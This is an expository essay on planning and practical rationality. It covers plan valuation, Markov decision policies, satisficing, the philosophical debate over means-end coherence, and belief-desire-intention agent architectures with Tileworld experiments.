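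The agent also needs a way to come up with candidate plans. Phillips, Morris and Cushman, in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, propose that people first bring to mind a few options, favouring those that have had high value in the past, and then evaluate them in the present context. This would keep the search small. It could also make people overlook an option that has usually been poor but would be excellent combined with their current plans.

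### The value of an unfinished plan

Most of a real master plan is schematic. Someone may intend to get to a meeting on Friday, redecorate in the spring and retire by the sea, without having decided how to do any of these things. It isn't obvious that such a plan has a definite expected value.

Pollock faces a small version of this problem when a plan leaves the order of its steps open. Suppose an agent plans to visit the bank and the market on Thursday, and the plan is worth 20 if the agent goes to the bank first and 12 if it goes to the market first. *Locally Global Planning* defines the plan's value as the average over the possible orders, weighted by how likely the agent is to follow each one, which gives 16 if they are equally likely. *Against Optimality* uses the lowest value, 12. If a rival plan for Thursday is worth 14, the agent should switch to it on the second definition but not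 on the first. If the agent will notice in time that it should go to the bank first, the original plan is really worth 20.

The same difficulty arises with high-level actions. Pollock points out that an agent can be more confident of driving across town by some route than by any particular route, because it can change its route when a road is closed. Leaving the route open can therefore raise a plan's value, by an amount that depends on how well the agent will find its way later. The agent has to estimate this before it knows what its choices will be. Pollock suggests valuing the master plan on several levels, both with and without the details, but leaves the method for further work.

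A largely schematic master plan therefore probably has no precise value. This often does little harm, because the agent needs only the difference in value between two master plans, and anything a change doesn't affect cancels out. In the example, the other plans contributed 55, but the train would still be better by 12 if they contributed 5 or 500. The agent needs reasonable estimates only for the trip and the report.

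The problem is serious when a choice affects many unfinished plans at once. Whether someone should accept a job abroad may depend on how they will fill in thirty years of vague intentions, and they may be unable to tell whether taking it would make their overall plan better or worse. If so, they can't use Pollock's principle to decide until they have worked out more of the plan.

### Policies that cover every state

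There is another way to remove differences of scope. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, present planning as a problem about *Markov decision processes*. Such a process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state will lead to each other state, and numbers for the rewards and costs. The present state must contain everything about the past that helps to predict the next state. A solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state. (In general, a policy can also depend on the time and on what the agent has observed.)

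Each possible course of events, or history *h*, has a value V(h), and a policy π makes some histories more probable than others. The expected value of the policy is:

EV(π) = Σ V(h) × Pr(h given π)

Since every policy covers every state, no policy can rank above its rivals by including more goals. Clashes also need no separate treatment. If flying makes the agent less likely to finish its report, the reward for the report will appear less often in the histories in which it flies.

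Boutilier and colleagues use the example of an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. It can never finish these tasks for good, because new mail and coffee requests keep arriving. If requests are frequent and delays are heavily penalized, the robot should wait in the coffee room before anyone asks for coffee. A planner that stopped at the first state with no outstanding tasks would have no reason to send it there.

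Pollock accepts that these methods get the logic of planning right, except that the agent must decide how far into the future to add up rewards, and any stopping point seems arbitrary to him. The usual solution is a *discount factor*, which gives later rewards less weight. With a factor of 0.9 and a reward of at most 10 at each step, even an infinite future is worth no more than 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. Discounting makes sense for a machine that has a 10% chance of breaking down permanently at each step. Without such a reason, discounting only replaces an arbitrary stopping point with an arbitrary rate, and Boutilier and colleagues themselves advise checking that it is appropriate.

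Pollock again objects mainly to the amount of computation. The robot's world has five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is holding coffee. That makes 400 states, which a computer can handle easily. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number, so twenty more would bring it to about 420 million. Boutilier and colleagues survey ways to reduce the work, such as grouping states whose differences don't matter. Pollock bets that such methods will never succeed in even moderately complex environments.

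His objection about the number of states is weaker than it looks, because an agent can follow a policy without ever working out the whole of it. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, give a procedure that chooses an action only for the agent's current state. It needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and produces a possible next state and a reward. The procedure simulates each action several times from the current state, does the same from every resulting state, and continues to a fixed depth. It then works back through this tree, averaging over the samples of each action and taking the best action at each point. Kearns and colleagues prove that the chosen action can be as close to the best as the user wants, and that the procedure's running time does not depend on the number of states.

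But the time does depend heavily on how far ahead the procedure looks. With two actions and three samples of each, every level multiplies the number of branches by six, which gives 1,296 after four levels and about 60 million after ten. The mathematical guarantee requires far more than three samples. Kearns and colleagues show that this exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions about the problem. (Treating "fly to the city" as a single step would reduce the number of levels.)

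A policy also removes differences of scope only for the things its states describe. If a designer leaves out the report to keep the problem small, the best policy for the trip may be to fly, and the agent makes the same mistake as before. Policies are therefore the better account where people can describe or simulate everything that matters, as they can for an office robot with three duties. Pollock's approach is more realistic for an agent exploring a strange planet, because the agent can start with the few plans it has and consider other things as it discovers that they matter.

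### Stopping at good enough

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon, one of the creators of GPS, had already questioned the search for the best option. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he criticises the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his alternatives and can calculate which is best. Simon instead proposed what came to be known as *satisficing*, in which the agent sets an *aspiration level*, a boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results, and takes the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers that much, without predicting every later offer.

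A satisficing agent stops looking once it finds a plan that is good enough, but it still needs a way to value the plans it finds. Suppose the aspiration level for the trip is 20. If the agent values each plan alone, both the plane and the train are good enough, and it will take whichever it thinks of first. If it values them by what they add to the master plan, only the train is good enough, with a value of 22. A satisficer therefore has as much reason as any other agent to judge plans in context.

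Pollock distinguishes his view from Simon's in two ways. First, a satisficer with an aspiration level of 25 would reject both journeys and stay at home, while Pollock's agent would provisionally accept any plan that improves on doing nothing. Second, a satisficer who has found a good enough plan would keep it even after discovering a better one, while Pollock's agent would switch. Both criticisms hold if the aspiration level is fixed, but Simon allows it to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find, so his satisficer would not stay at home for long.

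The two still differ over when the search ends. *Plans And Decisions* (Pollock, 2005) treats decision-making as a process that never terminates and has no precise target. A real agent must at some point stop comparing trains and do something else. Doyle and Wellman's condition that further planning must be worth the effort gives it a reason to stop.

In the house example, their condition again gives the seller an aspiration level. Suppose that offers are spread evenly between $10,000 and $20,000, that the seller can still accept an earlier offer, and that waiting for each new one costs $1,250. A seller with an offer of $15,000 has a 50% chance that the next will be better, by $2,500 on average. The expected gain from waiting is therefore $1,250, equal to the cost. The seller should wait if the best offer so far is below $15,000 and sell if it is above. A seller who doesn't know how offers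 are spread can't calculate this level and must guess it, then adjust it as offers come in.

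## Is it irrational to intend an end but not the means?

Suppose the agent has finished comparing plans. A strike has closed the airport, and only one train will reach the city in time for the Friday meeting. Tickets are on sale until midnight tonight. At ten to midnight, the agent intends to be at the meeting and believes that it won't get there unless it books tonight, but it does not intend to book. It goes to bed without booking, although it hasn't forgotten the ticket or decided to skip the meeting.

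*Means-end coherence* requires an agent that intends an end to also intend the means it believes necessary. Suppose a traveller intends to attend a meeting and believes it must buy a ticket tonight to get there, but doesn't intend to buy one. The traveller is irrational because its attitudes don't fit together, whether or not the meeting is worth attending. The irrationality doesn't consist in missing the meeting, since a traveller that wrongly believed it could buy a ticket in the morning would miss it too, but would only be mistaken. *Structural Rationality*, by Kiesewetter and Worsnip, gives a parallel case about belief, in which someone believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs.

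### Stating the fault exactly

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a more careful statement. An agent is incoherent if, at one and the same time:

- it intends to achieve an end;
- it believes that it will achieve the end only if it now intends a certain means;
- it does not intend that means.

The middle condition is restricted in three ways. The belief must be about a necessary means, because someone who intends to go to Alaska can rationally refuse to fly if he plans to go by sea. It must also be about *intending* the means. A dentist who knows that she can't remove a tooth without causing pain has to intend to use her instruments, but she doesn't have to intend the pain, since it will come anyway. Finally, the intention must be necessary *now*. A new doctoral student who knows that she will eventually have to submit some final paperwork can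 wait to form the intention to submit it.

So at breakfast the traveller could coherently not yet have intended to book, if it trusted itself to decide in the evening. By 11:50 p.m. it can no longer put off the decision.

The three conditions are seldom all met. Millgram, in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Michael Bratman's book of the same name, points out that there is rarely exactly one way to get something done. People who dislike one means usually look for another. Brunero's *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* discusses a broader theory, developed by Sergio Tenenbaum, that starts from what an agent is intentionally doing rather than what it intends, and covers sufficient means as well as necessary ones. But even the narrower requirement, which covers only necessary means, applies more often than Millgram's remark suggests. If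 an agent could take either of two trains and lets ticket sales close for both, it has still neglected a necessary means, which was to book one or the other.

Coherence is also different from having good reasons. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that she doesn't know contains petrol. Her intentions are coherent, but on many accounts of reasons she has no reason to mix that drink. Much of the dispute about means-end coherence is over how coherence and reasons are related.

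### Two readings of the requirement

The requirement has an "if" in it, and philosophers disagree about where to put the word "requires".

**Narrow scope:** If you intend the end and believe the means necessary, then rationality requires you to intend the means.

**Wide scope:** Rationality requires that, if you intend the end and believe the means necessary, you intend the means.

On the narrow reading, the traveller must intend to book. On the wide reading, which John Broome made prominent, it must make the whole conditional true, which it can do by intending to book, ceasing to intend to be at the meeting, or ceasing to believe that it must book tonight.

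The same combination of attitudes is irrational on both readings. In *The Property of Rationality*, Fink reports Broome's point that the choice between them doesn't affect whether an agent counts as fully rational. The readings differ on what an agent that already has this combination must do about it.

The usual objection to the narrow reading concerns bad ends. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend the killing. If he also ought to do whatever rationality requires, he ought to intend it. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, because the ruler seems to create a reason to intend the killing merely by deciding to stay in power.

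Someone who favours the narrow reading can avoid this by denying that people always ought to do what rationality requires. The requirement then specifies only what would fit the ruler's present intention, just as the rules of chess specify how a bishop may move without giving anyone a reason to play. But this gives up the idea that means-end coherence has authority over what people should do.

The wide reading avoids bootstrapping more directly. The ruler ought to bring his attitudes into line, and he can do that by giving up power. But this reading seems to treat all three ways of bringing attitudes into line as equally good. At ten to midnight, the traveller could persuade itself that the guard will probably let it on without a ticket. This would remove the incoherence as completely as booking would, but it looks like a much worse response.

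This objection is weaker than it first appears. Means-end coherence is one requirement among several, and another is that beliefs should follow the evidence. An agent that talks itself into trusting the guard becomes coherent by violating the evidence requirement, so the wide reading doesn't have to explain everything that is wrong with wishful thinking.

Giving up the end is a harder case for the wide reading. Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, compares it to being released from a promise. Someone who persuades a friend to release him from a promise has done nothing wrong, but he has escaped the promise rather than kept it. Similarly, an agent that drops its end seems to escape the pressure to take the means, while one that takes the means satisfies it. The wide reading doesn't distinguish between these. But an agent's reluctance to take the means is sometimes its best evidence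 that the end isn't worth having, and then dropping the end is the right response.

The wide reading also has trouble with an agent that cannot change its mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* supposes that the ruler can alter neither his intention to stay in power nor his belief about the rival, so he can become coherent only by intending the killing. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to take whatever means are necessary for what he ought to do, then he ought to intend the killing. Bratman answers that our reason to be coherent comes from a reason to govern ourselves, and that it lapses when we can no longer revise the end. Brunero objects that the ruler might not know he is stuck. If he deliberates carefully and then decides on the killing, he seems to be governing himself as much as anyone does. It would be simpler to deny that the ruler always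 ought to be coherent.

### Raz's case against instrumental rationality

Raz's *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005) is the most direct challenge to the authority of means-end coherence. Raz thinks that reasons for means come from the value of what they lead to, whether or not anyone has adopted it as an end. He imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and feeds her two-year-old only to stop it crying or to avoid prosecution. She still has a reason to feed the child properly, and therefore a reason to buy food, even though feeding the child is not one of her ends.

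He calls this the *facilitative principle*. If you have an undefeated reason to do something, you have a reason to follow any one of the available plans that would make it possible, but only one. If you have good reason to be in Oxford, you have a reason to drive there and a reason to take the train, but no reason to do both.

Raz uses the same idea against the wide reading. If there is a reason to *either* drop the end *or* take the means, doing either one complies with it, so there is a reason to do each. The ruler then has a reason to intend the killing, which the wide reading was supposed to prevent. Broome gives a counterexample to principles of this kind. A hungry person has a reason to relieve his hunger and could do so by eating a sandwich or by killing himself, but it sounds absurd to say that he has any reason to kill himself.

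If ends as such give no reasons, Raz has to explain what is wrong with someone who doesn't take the means to them. His example is a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows she must make an offer for it, but has no intention of ever making one. He thinks she is malfunctioning. She has what he calls an "executive defect", which makes her a less effective agent, and it is a defect even if she would be better off without the car.

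Raz then argues that this defect isn't specific to means and ends. A teacher who cares about teaching well may be too weak-willed to comment on his students' essays. Another teacher may believe that he ought to care about teaching well but be too weak-willed to start caring. The first fails to take a means and the second fails to adopt an end, but both fall short of the same standard. Chronic indecision can also keep people from choosing ends or means. Raz concludes that there is no distinct kind of rationality for means and ends, only rationality in general.

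Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, replies that Raz's examples are a reason to widen the idea of instrumental rationality to include both teachers, but not to abandon it. Both teachers fail to follow their own advice, which is a different fault from giving oneself bad advice, much as an invalid argument is different from an argument with false premises. Sobel's reply seems right, and it is compatible with most of Raz's account, because the remaining disagreement is largely about what the term covers.

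### Schroeder's weak reasons

Schroeder attacks a more basic assumption. He thinks that having an end may by itself give an agent a reason to take the necessary means, whereas Raz and most of his opponents take it for granted that it doesn't.

He begins by turning Raz's principle against him. Suppose there is any reason at all to function properly. An agent with an end can function properly by taking the means or by giving up the end. By the facilitative principle, it has a reason to do each, so it has a reason to take the means. Raz could escape only by showing that there is no reason whatever to function properly, which is hard to believe of something he calls an ideal. (He could also restrict the facilitative principle, as Broome's sandwich case suggests, but then his objection to the wide reading would fail as well.)

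Schroeder proposes that bad and pointless ends give reasons that are almost weightless. His examples are someone who wants to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn and someone who wants to become the world's most prolific axe-murderer. People don't usually mention reasons unless they are worth considering, so a very weak reason will sound like no reason. That would explain why it sounds false to say that the second person has a reason to sharpen his axe. Schroeder also claims that you have a reason to eat your car, namely that it contains your daily allowance of iron. This sounds less mad once he adds that the reason is about as poor as reasons can get.

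The car example shows that our sense that there is *no* reason for something is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the axe-murderer has a reason. The car contains iron, which is good for people, whereas nothing obviously counts in favor of the murders except that he intends them.

Schroeder also argues from an analogy with evidence. If you see a man you take to be Tom leave a library and pull a book from under his shirt, you have a reason to think that Tom stole it. That reason is weaker if Tom has an identical twin, and weaker still if there is a third identical brother. If you then notice a film crew and hear the director call for another take, the reason seems to disappear. Schroeder suggests that it has only become extremely weak, and that reasons to pursue terrible ends are also extremely weak rather than absent. But a reason that keeps getting weaker can eventually disappear, so his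 suggestion is possible but not compelling. The strongest support for his view is that it explains why taking the means satisfies a demand that dropping the end only avoids.

### Reasons that only seem to be there

Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, goes further than Raz and argues that there are no reasons to comply with rational requirements in general. A blog post also titled *Why Be Rational?* (2005) restates his bootstrapping argument. Rationality requires us to do what we *seem* to have conclusive reason to do. If we had conclusive reason to be rational, we would have conclusive reason to do whatever we seem to have conclusive reason to do, and the woman with the bottle would have conclusive reason to drink petrol.

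Kolodny still has to explain why we seem to be under pressure to meet rational requirements. On his *transparency account*, the pressure comes from our beliefs about reasons. The traveller presumably thinks there are good reasons to be at the meeting, so it seems to the traveller that there are good reasons to book. When we tell the traveller that it is being irrational, we draw its attention to reasons it already believes it has.

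This fits the traveller well, but it fits less well when someone intends to do something without seeing any reason to do it. The encyclopedia describes a man who cares most about his health but intends, out of habit, to have a cigarette. If he knew that he had to light the cigarette to smoke it but did not intend to light it, his attitudes would clash. Yet he might see no reason to smoke that could explain the pressure to intend to light it.

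### Is the fault really one of belief?

Some philosophers, whom their opponents call *cognitivists*, trace the clash to the agent's beliefs. They start from an observation by Gilbert Harman that, roughly speaking, people who intend to do something believe that they will do it. This is why it is a joke to say that you plan to fund your retirement by winning the lottery. If intending brings such a belief with it, and the traveller knows its own mind, it believes all of the following:

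1. I will be at the meeting.
2. I will be at the meeting only if I intend to book tonight.
3. I do not intend to book tonight.

These cannot all be true. Means-end coherence would then be a case of the requirement not to have inconsistent beliefs, and intentions would need no separate requirement. In R. Jay Wallace's more cautious version, intending an action involves only believing that it is possible.

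Bratman objects that people can be wrong about what they intend. Suppose the traveller sincerely but mistakenly believes "I intend to book tonight". If this replaces the third belief, the traveller's beliefs are consistent, although one is false. Its intentions have not changed, so if it is still irrational, the reason cannot be that its beliefs are inconsistent. A cognitivist might answer that this traveller is confused about itself, not irrational, which is somewhat plausible in such an unusual case.

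Raz objects more simply that the false belief does too little harm to explain the fault. Believing that you can do something impossible is usually bad because you waste effort trying, but an agent that never takes the means wastes no effort. Cognitivism may well identify something that usually accompanies means-end incoherence, but an inconsistency in the traveller's beliefs seems a poor explanation of why it should buy a ticket.

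### Self-governance or plain usefulness?

Bratman thinks that intentions have rational requirements of their own. He first defended these requirements as useful, because people with limited time and attention get more of what they care about if they make plans and fill in the means. But a habit can be useful in general and pointless on a particular occasion. For example, a man might enjoy a week of intending to enter a poetry competition. He knows that entries close tonight, but he does not intend to send anything. If he dropped the plan, he would lose a pleasant week, and if he entered, he would have to write a poem. He is better off keeping the intention without intending the means, so usefulness gives him no reason to be coherent.

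Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, therefore adds a further reason. He argues that the norms of planning track conditions under which a planning agent governs itself, both at a moment and over time. An agent governs itself only if there is a fact about where it stands. The traveller in bed is committed to going but is letting the only train leave without it, so neither attitude clearly represents where it stands. If it has a reason to govern itself, it has a reason to be coherent even when a lapse would do no harm.

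Millgram doubts that Bratman's appeal to self-governance will persuade Raz. If the argument is that we have self-governance as an end and need coherence for it, then it is an argument from end to means, and Raz denies that having an end gives anyone a reason. Bratman says that coherence is part of self-governance, not a tool for producing it, but Millgram thinks a part can still be a means. Millgram also wonders how much people care about governing themselves, given that they have children and take jobs with capricious employers. His best example is a battalion commander who acts on other people's orders. If the commander fails to plan coherently, he makes the same mistake as someone who runs his own life and fails to plan coherently, so the explanation should be the same too.

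In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, another review of the same book, Stone sees no need for the extra reason. If someone said that he intended to become a lawyer but had no intention of going to law school, Stone would ask whether he was joking. In Stone's view, intentions exist to make action coherent, as beds exist for sleeping in. An intention that does this badly is defective, and one that does it badly enough is not an intention at all.

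Stone suspects that the poet doesn't really intend to enter. That may be right, but if it were true of every agent who seems incoherent, nobody would ever intend an end but not the means. Raz allows that someone who makes no move towards the glass on his desk probably doesn't have the end of drinking from it now. More complicated ends also show in a person's other preparations, and in guilt or inner conflict. If someone has written six poems for the competition, told his family and then let the deadline pass with growing dismay, he did intend to enter.

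The usefulness of means-end coherence, together with Raz's idea of malfunction, seems enough to explain what is wrong with someone who intends an end but not the means. A smoke alarm that fails on a night without a fire is still defective, because its purpose is to detect fires. Usefulness cannot give us a reason to be coherent on every occasion, but only someone who thinks there must always be such a reason needs Bratman's argument.

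### An agent whose end is worthless

The case of the grass-counter shows why the difference between these views matters. Suppose he intends to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn and believes he will succeed only if he now intends to apply for security clearance tonight, but he does not intend to apply. Suppose also that the counting is worth nothing, even as a pastime.

| View | Does he have a reason to apply? | What is wrong with him? |
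|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope, if he ought to be rational | Yes, he ought to apply | He isn't doing what he ought to do |
| Wide scope | Not from his end alone | He has neither applied nor revised his end or his belief |
| Raz | No | His capacity to act on his ends is malfunctioning |
| Schroeder | Yes, but an almost weightless one | He fails to satisfy a demand that his end creates |
| Kolodny | No | If he thinks the counting worthwhile, he ignores what he takes to be a reason |
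| Cognitivism | Not from his end alone | His beliefs are inconsistent |
| Bratman | Not to apply in particular, as long as he can drop the plan | There is no clear answer to where he stands |
| Stone | Only whatever reasons led him to make the plan | His intention isn't doing what intentions are for |

Raz does accept that ends matter when they are worth pursuing. Today's marathon matters far more to someone trying to run one every day in August than it would to anyone else. The grass-counter's end cannot strengthen his reasons in this way, because he had no reason to adopt it.

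A friend who knew that the counting was worthless would tell him to give it up, and if he did, his attitudes would not be incoherent on any of these views. The views differ only about what is true of him while he keeps the plan. The same applies to a would-be murderer who never gets round to buying the poison. On Raz's view he is a defective agent, even though the defect benefits his intended victim.

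## Why commit to an unfinished plan, and when should it be reconsidered?

People usually commit to a plan before they have finished it. They settle the main point early and leave the rest for later, rather than putting off the whole decision until they have to act or working out every detail at once. On Monday, for example, the traveller decides to be at the Friday meeting without yet choosing between the plane and the train.

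Michael Bratman built his *planning theory of intention* around this habit. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, describes people as "planning creatures" and treats intentions as parts of plans that coordinate what they do at different times and with other people. He argues against reducing intentions to desires and beliefs, partly because people sometimes have to choose between options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. A traveller who finds the plane and the train equally attractive and picks the train has added something that those desires and beliefs did not supply.

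Unlike desires, intentions also have to be consistent with each other. Bratman can want to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing he can't do both, without being irrational, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. His reason is practical, since plans can't coordinate anyone's activities unless it is possible to carry them all out.

This does not stop an agent from *trying* for two things it can't both have. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but each target is so difficult that trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. The strategy is sensible, so he concludes that he doesn't intend to hit both and, since the two targets are alike, that he intends to hit neither. A traveller who joins the waiting lists for two full trains is in a similar position.

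### What an unfinished plan does

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes two ways a plan can be partial. It can leave some periods of time empty, or settle an end and leave the means open. In the paper's example, a woman plans to give a lecture, buy a book on the way back, attend a meeting and collect her child from school. She hasn't decided what to do between the meeting and the school run, or which credit card to use for the book.

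Agents leave gaps in their plans because they have limited time to think and limited knowledge of the future. If the traveller chose its bus to the station on Monday, it might have to choose again because the timetable had changed by Friday. Deciding early to attend the meeting is still useful, for several reasons.

The decision gives the traveller a specific problem to solve, which is how to get to the venue by 9:00. The traveller no longer has to compare everything it could do on Friday. Means-end coherence also requires the traveller to choose a way of getting there before it is too late to use it.

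The decision also rules out other options. If a friend suggests breakfast at home on Friday, the traveller can decline without weighing the breakfast against the meeting. The more detailed the plan, the more it rules out. The traveller can still accept dinner at home on Thursday before choosing a train, but not after booking one for Thursday evening. Similarly, Bratman and his colleagues point out that someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can also plan to buy a book, as long as she hasn't decided to pay for it in cash.

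When making other plans, the traveller can assume it will be in the city on Friday and arrange to have lunch there with a friend.

These advantages disappear if the traveller reopens the question every few hours, because it then saves no thinking and the friend can't rely on the lunch. A plan must therefore be *stable*, meaning that the agent doesn't readily reconsider it. But the traveller made its plan without knowing everything that might happen by Friday, so it must sometimes be willing to reconsider.

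### A design for agents with limited time

Bratman and his colleagues turned these ideas into a design for a program, later known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). The program stores beliefs, desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes for action. It has four main processes:

- The *means-end reasoner* proposes ways to fill in a partial plan. It can run at any time, but it must run when the plan is about to become incoherent.
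- The *opportunity analyser* proposes options when something in the world changes, including options that serve no end the agent has already adopted.
- The *filtering process* has two parts that work side by side. A *compatibility filter* passes on the options that fit the agent's plans. An *override mechanism* picks out options that the agent should consider even though they don't fit.
- *Deliberation* weighs the options that get through and adds the chosen one to the agent's plans.

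Suppose the traveller has a refundable $60 train ticket, and a colleague offers a free lift. The opportunity analyser proposes the lift, but the compatibility filter blocks it because the traveller can't go by both car and train. Normally, the traveller would then stop considering the lift. But if the designer has set the override to pick out any option that saves at least $50, the traveller will compare the lift with the train. It may still keep the ticket, perhaps because it can work on its report on the train.

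Filtering has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. One quick method is to check whether an option overlaps in time and place with something the agent already intends to do. Bratman and his colleagues call such a filter "leaky" if it lets through incompatible options and "clogged" if it blocks compatible ones.

Setting the override is harder. When an incompatible option comes up, an agent is *cautious* if it reconsiders its plan and *bold* if it doesn't. Bratman and his colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that has come to repair a computer display and intends to replace the picture tube.

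| What Rosie finds | What it does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, because it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, because repair is only slightly better and the comparison took too long |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, because the thinking changed nothing |
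| There is a spare tube, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two would be easy | Carries on | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would displace important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case Rosie installs the worse tube, but Rosie's design is not at fault, because the better tube's advantage was too small to justify the deliberation needed to choose it.

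No override can avoid every mistake. To reopen a question only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, it would have to know the result in advance, which would make deliberation unnecessary. A less cautious agent wastes less time deliberating but misses more opportunities. The best level of caution depends on what is at stake. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever doing so might save one, even though this will sometimes waste time. The agent could also adjust its own level of caution, becoming bolder if its deliberations repeatedly change nothing and more cautious if it keeps missing good options.

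### Acting before the plan is complete

IRMA is a *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) system. Beliefs, desires and intentions represent such a system's informational, motivational and deliberative states, respectively (Rao and Georgeff 1995). According to Pollock, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987, was the first BDI architecture to be implemented.

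PRS normally picks a plan that suits its goal and the current situation from a library of plans that people wrote in advance, whereas STRIPS builds a plan out of individual actions. PRS then starts to carry out the plan. When it reaches a step that is itself a goal, it picks another plan from the library for that step.

A traveller who worked this way might choose "go by train" on Monday, expand "book the journey" and pay for a ticket. "Reach the station" would remain an unexpanded goal until Friday morning. If the buses were not running that morning, the traveller could take a taxi without repairing the plan.

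The drawback is that the traveller starts acting before it knows it can finish. It might buy a non-refundable ticket for a 5:30 train and later discover that it can't get to the station at that hour. Late expansion therefore suits steps that an agent can usually find some way to carry out. If a later step may prove impossible, the agent should check it before doing anything it can't undo.

### Several plans at once

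An agent that carries out several plans at once can also ruin one by working on another. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (Yao, Alechina and Logan) gives the example of a Mars rover that has to test soil at A and recharge its battery at B. The rover has enough power to reach either place, but not to continue to the other without recharging, so it can achieve both goals only by going to B first.

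Many systems handle such choices with a *goal-plan tree*. Under each goal, the tree lists alternative plans, of which the agent needs only one. Under each plan, it lists the actions and subgoals that the agent must complete. By looking through the trees for all its intentions, the agent can choose plans and alternate between them to avoid conflicts.

These trees become unwieldy when a goal doesn't specify the order of its parts. An agent can do ten errands in 3,628,800 different orders, and a tree that represented all of them would be enormous. Trees also can't easily represent a condition that must hold throughout a plan, such as never climbing a slope steeper than 5% on the way to a location.

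In 2024, Yao and colleagues proposed representing such *temporally extended goals* with *reward machines*, which are small diagrams that track progress. For a rover that must reach a certain cell without falling into a hole, the machine has three states. It starts in the first, moves to the second and gives a reward if the rover reaches the cell, and moves to the third if the rover falls into a hole. After each observation, the agent updates the machines for all its intentions, including suspended ones, so one visit to a place can count towards two intentions that require it.

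The agent drops a goal when it achieves the goal or breaks a condition that the goal imposes. A plan can be any procedure that supplies the next step, not just a written list of steps, so a person can write the overall sequence of tasks and leave the detailed movements to a learned policy.

### When to drop an intention

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three *commitment strategies*, rules for how long an agent keeps an intention. The paper represents the future as a tree whose branches are courses of events the agent can choose between. Something is still an option if it happens on at least one branch. In the table, φ is what the agent intends to bring about, such as being at the meeting.

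| Strategy | The agent intends φ until | If every route to the city closes | If the meeting stops being one of its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes φ | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention |
| Single-minded | It believes φ, or no longer believes that φ is an option | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | It believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal | Drops it | Drops it |

Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable. When the routes close, the open-minded traveller stops believing that the meeting is achievable, so the meeting can no longer be a goal and the traveller drops the intention.

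Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. This follows because they assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and a blind agent drops an intention only when it believes that it has succeeded. So if every route is closed, the traveller must eventually believe, falsely, that it attended the meeting. The agent is guaranteed to actually succeed if all its beliefs are true, even those about the future, but Rao and Georgeff admit that real agents can rarely meet this condition. They also note that the theorem holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

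They also describe a mixed strategy, in which an agent is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. A traveller that followed it could lose interest in the meeting and cancel the trip. But as long as it wanted to attend and the train was still running, it would refuse a lift that was better in every way. The strategies therefore help an agent decide when to abandon an intention, but not when to look for something better.

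### Experiments in the Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for comparing ways of controlling deliberation. A robot moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear as it works. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend on the environment, so they made both the world and the robot adjustable.

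In one version, the robot deliberates by estimating the value of each hole *h*:

LV(h) = score(h) ÷ [distance from the robot to h + Σ 2 × distance from h to each tile it needs]

The formula doubles the distance between the hole and a tile, perhaps because the robot has to go from the hole to the tile and back. For example, a hole that is worth 12 points, is 4 steps away and needs one tile from the cell next to it has a value of 12 ÷ (4 + 2) = 2.

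The override uses a simpler test, under which the robot reconsiders only if a new hole is worth more than its current target by over a set number of points. If that number is 5, a robot heading for a 6-point hole will ignore a 9-point hole but will stop to consider one worth 12.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares agents that reconsidered their plans at different intervals in a simplified Tileworld. Cautious agents reconsidered at every clock tick, bold agents only after completing their current plan, and a third type after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

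A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one tick, and making a plan takes two.

| Agent | Ticks spent planning | Ticks spent moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans once | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Plans every five steps | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Plans before every step | 20 | 10 | 30 |

If the holes stay where they are, the bold agent can fill five in the time the cautious agent takes to fill two. But if the hole disappears after six ticks, the bold agent has taken four steps and will walk another six to an empty cell. The cautious agent has taken only two steps and is about to plan again, so it will notice straight away that the hole is gone.

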